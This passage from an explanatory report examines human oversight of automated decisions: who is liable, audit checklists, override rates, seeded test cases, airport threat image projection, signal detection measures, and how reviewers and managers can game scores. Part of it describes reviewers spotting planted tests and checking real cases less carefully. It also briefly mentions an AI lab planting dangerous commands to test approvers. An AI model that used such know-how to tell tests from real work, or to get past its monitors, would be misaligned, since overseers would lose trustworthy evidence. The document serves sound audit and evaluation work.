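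Chiodo and colleagues worry about scapegoating, and cite the Tempe crash as a case where the driver bore both criminal and civil liability. The claim about civil liability is doubtful, because Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash.

There is still a good case for keeping professionals liable. The radiologist has a licence and the training to disagree with the software, and she may be the only person who looks at this patient's scan before he is sent home. If following the software were a complete defence, she would be safest always agreeing with it. Schneier makes the related argument that a company that replaces doctors with AI shouldn't escape liability for dangerously wrong advice, because a doctor who gave the same advice would be liable for malpractice.

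The argument is weaker where fear of a lawsuit pushes the radiologist to agree with the software, as the experiments with mock jurors suggest it may. One answer is to judge her by what a competent radiologist could have seen in the time she was given, and to make the agency or hospital pay for what she missed because that time was too short. Whoever saves money by shortening reviews would then also pay for the resulting errors.

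### What a reviewer changes

How human review affects an organisation's liability depends on who employs the reviewer, who suffers the harm and which country's law applies.

| Situation | Effect on the organisation's liability |
|---|---|
| A US medical manufacturer has properly warned the doctor | Can remove liability for failure to warn the patient |
| The deployer has promised to indemnify the provider for approved decisions | Moves the final cost to the deployer, but the injured person can still sue the provider |
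| An outsider shares the fault, in a place where each party pays only its own share | Divides it, as in *Benavides* |
| The organisation's own employee is careless | Leaves it with the whole loss, and may create liability that software alone would not have |
| A defective product and a third party's mistake cause an injury, under the EU directive | Leaves the manufacturer's debt to the injured person unchanged |
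| A company relies on members of the public to check its AI's answers | Left it unchanged in the German ruling |
| The organisation has promised customers that a human will decide | Can add a contract claim, as the plaintiffs argue in *Lokken* |

Several of these answers are provisional. The Eleventh Circuit could still decide that McGee was the sole cause, which would give manufacturers a strong defence whenever a supervising human behaves recklessly. Even if Tesla loses, the ruling may not extend to reviewers, because the case concerns a driver watching a system that acts unless he intervenes. A reviewer's approval is closer to the harm because the decision can't take effect without it, and a provider will argue that this makes the approval a fresh and independent human decision.

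Courts don't seem to have settled whether that argument succeeds when the reviewer had too little time or information to decide anything. To get a ruling, a claimant would have to prove how long the reviewer took, what she saw and what her employer expected of her. The defendants hold most of that evidence, and companies often settle before a court sees it.

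## How oversight is tested and audited

An organisation can find out what its reviewers can catch without waiting for a lawsuit. Suppose the manager of the benefits office gives an auditor a written policy, the caseworkers' training certificates and a log of 10,000 approvals, each with a name and a date. These records prove that the office has human oversight, but they would look the same if no caseworker had ever stopped a wrong cut. To find out whether review changes what claimants receive, the auditor has to know which cuts were wrong and what the caseworkers did about them.

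### Checklists

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether a company meets the oversight duties in the EU AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the company has warned its overseers about over-reliance, trained them and given them a stop button. Researchers can also run an empirical test, in which they watch overseers at work for a set time and measure whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when necessary and choose the right outputs to override.

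A checklist takes little effort, but a company can tick every item while its reviewers miss most errors. A test measures what the reviewers catch, but it needs people who can run experiments, and the result may not hold for another office or the next version of the software. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing where the answers are unclear. It would be safer to base the decision to test on the stakes, because an office with passive reviewers can still give clear answers on a checklist.

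They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one available. When they wrote, CEN and CENELEC in Europe and ISO and IEC internationally were still working on such standards. A company can guard against explaining away a bad result by writing down before a test what would count as failure.

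The EDPS (2026), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, published a self-assessment checklist for those institutions in May. It builds on the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One condition in that report, according to Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), is that operators can act independently without fear of repercussions. DLA Piper notes that the checklist also covers logs, performance indicators, appeals and root-cause analysis after failures. An institution can't complete those items honestly without some data on how its decisions turned out. But it assesses its own answers, and having a performance indicator doesn't mean that its oversight works well.

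By contrast, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) is explicitly not a checklist, because some of its questions won't fit every process. It is for both the people who design reviews and those who carry them out.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding goals. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails. In error detection, the person finds and overrides wrong outputs. Synergy also requires the person to leave correct outputs alone, so that the person and the system together do better than either alone.

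They also offer a template for recording who oversees a system, what signals they receive and how they can intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it showed that two people shared responsibility for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. That is useful to know before launch, but it doesn't show how many errors the two would catch. Mao and colleagues have a similar method for documenting gaps in responsibility. Experts rated the resulting documents higher on six of seven measures of quality, but most of the people who tried the method were students, and nobody measured whether it improved oversight.

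### What an override rate can show

Auditors often start with the override rate because it is already in the log. But a low rate can come from passive reviewers as well as from accurate software, as Poland's job centre clerks showed. Ghanem would compare the override rate with the system's measured error rate because, in his view, an operator who never overrides a machine that makes errors is not reviewing, regardless of what is written in the process document.

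Whether an unbroken run of confirmations suggests missed errors depends on the number of files and the software's error rate. If the software gets 5 percent of cuts wrong, the chance that 200 files contain no errors is about 1 in 28,500, so a caseworker who confirms 200 in a row has almost certainly let some through. At an error rate of one in a thousand, 200 files will contain no errors 82 percent of the time, and confirming them all is probably correct.

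A higher override rate isn't necessarily reassuring either. Each reviewer in this table overrides 136 of 4,000 outputs, or 3.4 percent, and 200 of the 4,000 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only wrong outputs | 136 | 0 | 64 |
| Overrides some of each | 60 | 76 | 216 |
| Overrides at random | 7 | 129 | 322 |

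The log would show the same override rate for all three, so an auditor can tell them apart only by knowing the right answers. Seeded cases serve this purpose because they are planted with the right answers already known. Anthropic used this method when it planted dangerous commands among its testers' approval prompts, but airports have far more experience with it.

### Threat image projection

Airport screeners look for weapons and bombs in X-ray images of bags, but almost never see one. In threat image projection, software adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. This gives screeners regular feedback, which they would otherwise lack. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that EU rules have led many airports to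 set a minimum hit rate. Screeners who fall below it must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88 percent of the projected threats, and earlier studies found rates of about 80 to 90 percent. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, 34 percent were rated unrealistic, after correction for how the sample was drawn. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of images with loose items in a tray but only 8 percent of those with a bag.

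Riz à Porta and colleagues think the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch, because unrealistic images are generally easier to spot. The hit rate is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected images also do better in a separate certification test.

The number of test images matters too. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people detect a smaller share of targets when 2 percent of images contain one than when 50 percent do. When targets are rarer, people also look at fewer objects in each image and become less willing to report a target. Adding test threats can therefore make screeners better at finding real ones. Similarly, a benefits office that seeds errors for a single month may overestimate how well its reviewers usually catch them, because errors are more common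 that month.

Undercover tests have produced far worse results. Good Morning America reported that American checkpoints had failed 95 percent of the time to stop inspectors smuggling weapons or explosives, and that they did better two years later, though still poorly. The two kinds of test aren't directly comparable, because the inspectors tried to hide what they carried and tested the entire checkpoint, including its equipment and procedures. So a good X-ray hit rate doesn't show that an airport would stop an attacker. Similarly, a caseworker may reject every wrong benefit cut she sees, but claimants still lose money if the payment system doesn't apply her decisions.

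### A worked audit

Suppose the benefits office hides 200 wrong cuts among 3,800 that independent checkers have confirmed as correct against payslips. It blocks payments on the planted files so that the test can't affect a claimant. Over several weeks, one caseworker reviews all 4,000 cuts and refuses 60 of the wrong ones and 76 of the correct ones.

- Her override rate is (60 + 76)/4,000 = 3.4 percent.
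- Her hit rate, H, is 60/200 = 30 percent.
- Her false override rate, F, is 76/3,800 = 2 percent.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates a reviewer's ability to spot errors from her willingness to act. Each file is assumed to give her some degree of suspicion. Wrong cuts arouse more of it on average than correct ones, but the two overlap, and she refuses a cut when her suspicion passes a certain threshold. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Her ability, called sensitivity, is

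d' = z(H) − z(F) = −0.524 − (−2.054) ≈ 1.53

and the position of her threshold, called the criterion, is

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2 = −(−0.524 − 2.054)/2 ≈ 1.29

A reviewer who can't distinguish wrong cuts from correct ones has a d' of 0. A c of 0 is neutral, and a positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to override. This caseworker can partly tell the two apart, since she refuses wrong cuts 15 times as often as correct ones, but she rarely refuses any. The office should therefore look at her incentives and confidence as well as her skill. Training her to read payslips might not help much if she still has to write a note and argue with her supervisor each time she refuses a cut.

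Some reluctance to refuse is sensible when errors are rare. In this model, her threshold is about right if the office considers a missed error 2.6 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If the office considers it five times as bad, she refuses too rarely. If it counts all errors equally, she refuses too often, and her review leaves 216 errors, compared with 200 for the software alone. She achieves some error detection but no synergy, as Gaube and colleagues define those terms.

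The figure for d' also depends on an assumption that doesn't always hold. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked professional screeners to inspect some bags as usual and to clear others only if they could recognise every object as harmless. Among those who followed the stricter instruction, the hit rate for familiar threats rose from 79 to 90 percent, but false alarms rose from 9 to 25 percent. Their d' fell from 2.25 to 2.01, as if they had become less skilled, although eye tracking showed that they looked at the threats about as often as before.

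The usual formula for d' assumes that suspicion varies as much among wrong cases as among correct ones. In baggage screening it varies more among the wrong ones, perhaps because some threats are much harder to see than others. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also reporting a second measure that allows for this:

dₐ = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

Here s is the spread among correct cases divided by the spread among wrong ones. With the suggested value of s = 0.5, the caseworker's dₐ is about 0.64.

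The choice of measure can change what the office should do. Suppose the office encourages her to refuse more cuts, and her false overrides rise from 2 to 5 percent. She will catch about 45 percent of the errors if the assumption behind d' is right, but only about 37 percent if s is 0.5. If the office considers a missed error as bad as five false overrides, it would gain from the change in the first case and lose in the second. Sterchi and colleagues caution that 0.5 may not suit every task, and nobody has measured s for benefit files. The office would learn more by dropping the written note for a month and repeating the audit.

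It can also use the log to check why she missed errors. If she opened the payslip in 100 of the 140 wrong cuts she confirmed, she probably saw the evidence but misread it or chose not to act. If she opened it in only 10, she confirmed most of the cuts without looking at the evidence.

A sample of 200 seeded errors gives a rough estimate of one person's hit rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 24 to 37 percent. If ten caseworkers had shared the files and one had caught 6 of her 20 errors, her interval would be about 15 to 52 percent. The office could still judge the team, but it shouldn't rank or discipline individuals on so little evidence.

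### Tests for each role

Seeded cases mainly test authorization. Monitors and accountable owners need other tests.

| Role | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it changes outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Signatures and training certificates | Enough time per case, access to the evidence, and overrides that take effect |
| Monitor | A rota and a stop button | Halts in time during unannounced drills |
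| Accountable owner | A job title and quarterly reports | Reports that led to a new threshold, a larger budget or a halted deployment |

An auditor should compare the time a reviewer spends on each file, not just her average, with the time a competent person needs. A reviewer who spends two seconds on each of 90 files and 82 seconds on each of the other ten averages ten seconds per file, but she has barely looked at most of them. Ghanem also suggests occasionally testing reviewers without the machine's help, because someone who can't do the task unaided has little to contribute.

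To test whether caseworkers miss errors because they lack evidence, the auditor can plant the same kind of error in files with and without a payslip. If caseworkers catch far more errors with the payslip, the office can add payslips to the files, which is cheaper than retraining everyone.

The auditor should then trace each override to its final outcome. Suppose a supervisor reverses 50 of a caseworker's 60 correct refusals. The caseworker's hit rate is still 30 percent, but the office stops only 5 percent of the errors. The auditor should also check what happened to the caseworker afterwards, for example whether her manager counted the refusals against her.

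A drill is the monitor's equivalent of a seeded case. The auditor could place a fake payment to a changed bank account in the furniture wholesaler's queue and time how long the fraud analyst takes to stop it. The share of drills in which she beats the 30-minute limit is more useful than her average time. Over 20 drills she might average 22 minutes but take too long in six of them, so she would lose the money 30 percent of the time. Even 20 successes out of 20 are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14 percent.

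When she fails a drill, Gaube and colleagues' conditions for monitoring and intervention help to find the cause. The software may not have shown her the new account, or she may have missed it or misunderstood it. She may also have known what was wrong but lacked the authority to act, or been too late to stop the payment. The finance director would need a different remedy for each cause. Some drills should also include the full halt that Ghanem wants organisations to practise.

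To test whether oversight has an accountable owner, the auditor can check what changed after past reports that found a problem. Suppose the benefits office's monthly sample contains 30 wrong cuts, more than the 24 that trigger its stop rule. The auditor should find either a suspension in the system log within days of that result or a signed decision to ignore the rule. If there is neither, no one acted on the result.

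*Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found this weakness in threat image projection, which the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used to test its airport screeners. Airport managers had to check each screener's scores every month and send anyone below a target for retraining, but nearly 14 percent of airports reported no results in fiscal 2013. TSA had switched the tests off on some new X-ray machines for an extended period because of software problems, and it had no process for finding out which airports hadn't reported.

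Managers at all ten airports that GAO contacted used the scores locally. TSA's headquarters used them to adjust its library of test images, but hadn't systematically analysed them for national trends. An airport could therefore send one screener back to training without TSA noticing that screeners across the country were missing the same kind of bomb. GAO recommended that TSA collect complete data, analyse it nationally and track whether it carried out the recommendations from its covert tests. In a later review, GAO observed 26 covert tests and found that TSA had improved the tests but still needed to address the vulnerabilities they exposed.

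### When reviewers recognise the test

A reviewer who can spot planted cases may check them carefully and approve real ones with little scrutiny. TSA's *Covert Testing* describes how officers adapt until they consistently discover the testers' methods, so the testers have to design harder tests. Caseworkers could similarly learn to recognise planted files, for instance if all the invented claimants opened their accounts on the same day.

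To make planted test files harder to spot, the office could use old files in which it has already confirmed an error, with the names and dates changed. These files would also contain the kinds of mistakes the software makes. A caseworker who catches misplaced decimal points may still miss every error involving back pay, so an auditor who invents simple errors will overestimate how many real ones caseworkers catch. To check whether the planted files blend in, the auditor can mix them with ordinary files and ask caseworkers to pick them out. If the files blend in, caseworkers should do no better than chance.

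Reviewers also learn to recognize particular tests. In Sterchi and colleagues' experiment, screeners working as usual caught 79 percent of the threats they knew from their training system but only 58 percent of new ones. Ghanem recommends keeping test sets secret and changing them regularly. The office should still tell caseworkers that it uses seeded cases, because they are more likely to accept a test they know about than one they discover.

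### When nobody knows the right answer

The worked audit was unusually reliable because checkers had already verified that the 3,800 cuts were correct. Without that check, the office might count every refusal of an unseeded cut as a mistake. If 5 percent of those cuts, or 190, were wrong and the caseworker caught 30 percent of them, 57 of her 76 supposed mistakes would be correct refusals. Her actual false override rate would be about 0.5 percent, not 2 percent, and her d' would be about 2.0. The office would have underrated her for catching errors it didn't know about. It can avoid most of this distortion by checking her 76 refusals, which is much quicker than checking all 3,800 files.

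Some decisions have no agreed answer to check against. Experts may disagree about a scan or a job applicant. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once.

An auditor can ask several experts to decide each case separately, then test reviewers only on the cases where the experts agree. This gives the test reliable answers but leaves out the difficult cases, so reviewers will probably score better than they do in ordinary work. Where the experts disagree, the auditor can check whether reviewers considered the relevant evidence and gave reasons that an affected person could challenge. This check tests the quality of the process, so the office shouldn't present the result as an accuracy rate.

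### Scores and the people who set them

Once a score affects people's pay or jobs, they find ways to improve it without improving their work. If the benefits office rewards caseworkers for their hit rate alone, the caseworker in the audit could raise hers by moving to a neutral threshold. She would then catch about 78 percent of the errors with no more skill than before, but she would also refuse about 845 correct cuts, or 22 percent. A target for the override rate would be worse, because she could meet it by refusing cuts at random. The office should report hits, false overrides and the time she spent together.

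Managers can improve a score by making the test easier. TSA's headquarters may replace test images that nearly everyone catches, and it reviews those that screeners often miss in case they are unrealistically hard. Both practices are reasonable, but an official who wanted better results could label every difficult image unrealistic. Because screeners complained of unnecessary anxiety, TSA split its annual skills test into quarterly parts and allowed practice runs. Pass rates then rose in 2015. Calmer screeners or an easier test could each explain the rise, so the scores alone can't show that screening improved.

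The choice of examiner can also affect results. First-time pass rates in the same test fell in 2010 when TSA replaced an outside contractor with its own staff, who marked less flexibly, according to TSA officials. This is only one case, but it shows that outside examiners aren't always stricter than internal ones. GAO reported that TSA also considered the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes, which used role players at airports, unreliable.

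A company that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one next year. An auditor can please the client without falsifying anything, by testing only easy errors or leaving out the night shift. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors from a pool, paying them from a levy on the companies, and receiving the results at the same time as the client. The auditor should also choose the seeded cases and keep them secret from the managers whose staff are tested.

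### Logs that can be used against the reviewer

All of these tests need good records. For each decision, the benefits office should log the software's version and proposal, the evidence on the screen, the documents the caseworker opened, how long she spent, her final decision and whether anybody later reversed it. If she records her own figure before seeing the software's, the log should keep both. Ghanem suggests auditing these records for missing fields, because a gap can show that the reviewer never received the evidence.

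The same records can be used against the caseworker. If a claimant loses her flat after a wrongful benefit cut, the log may show that the caseworker spent ten seconds on the file and didn't open the payslip. A manager can use that to discipline the caseworker, and a court may order the office to hand over the log, as the Minnesota court did with UnitedHealth's performance and discipline records. Caseworkers who know this may open every document without reading it and leave files on the screen while they do something else. The office would then record longer reviews without any more careful checking.

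Keeping no log would protect both careless reviewers and careless managers. The office should use seeded cases for training first, as airports do when a screener's hit rate falls too low, and reserve discipline for serious or repeated neglect. It should also record the conditions it set, including the number of files in the queue, the caseworker's hourly target and any missing documents. A tribunal could then see, for example, that a caseworker spent ten seconds on a file because her manager had given her 360 files an hour.
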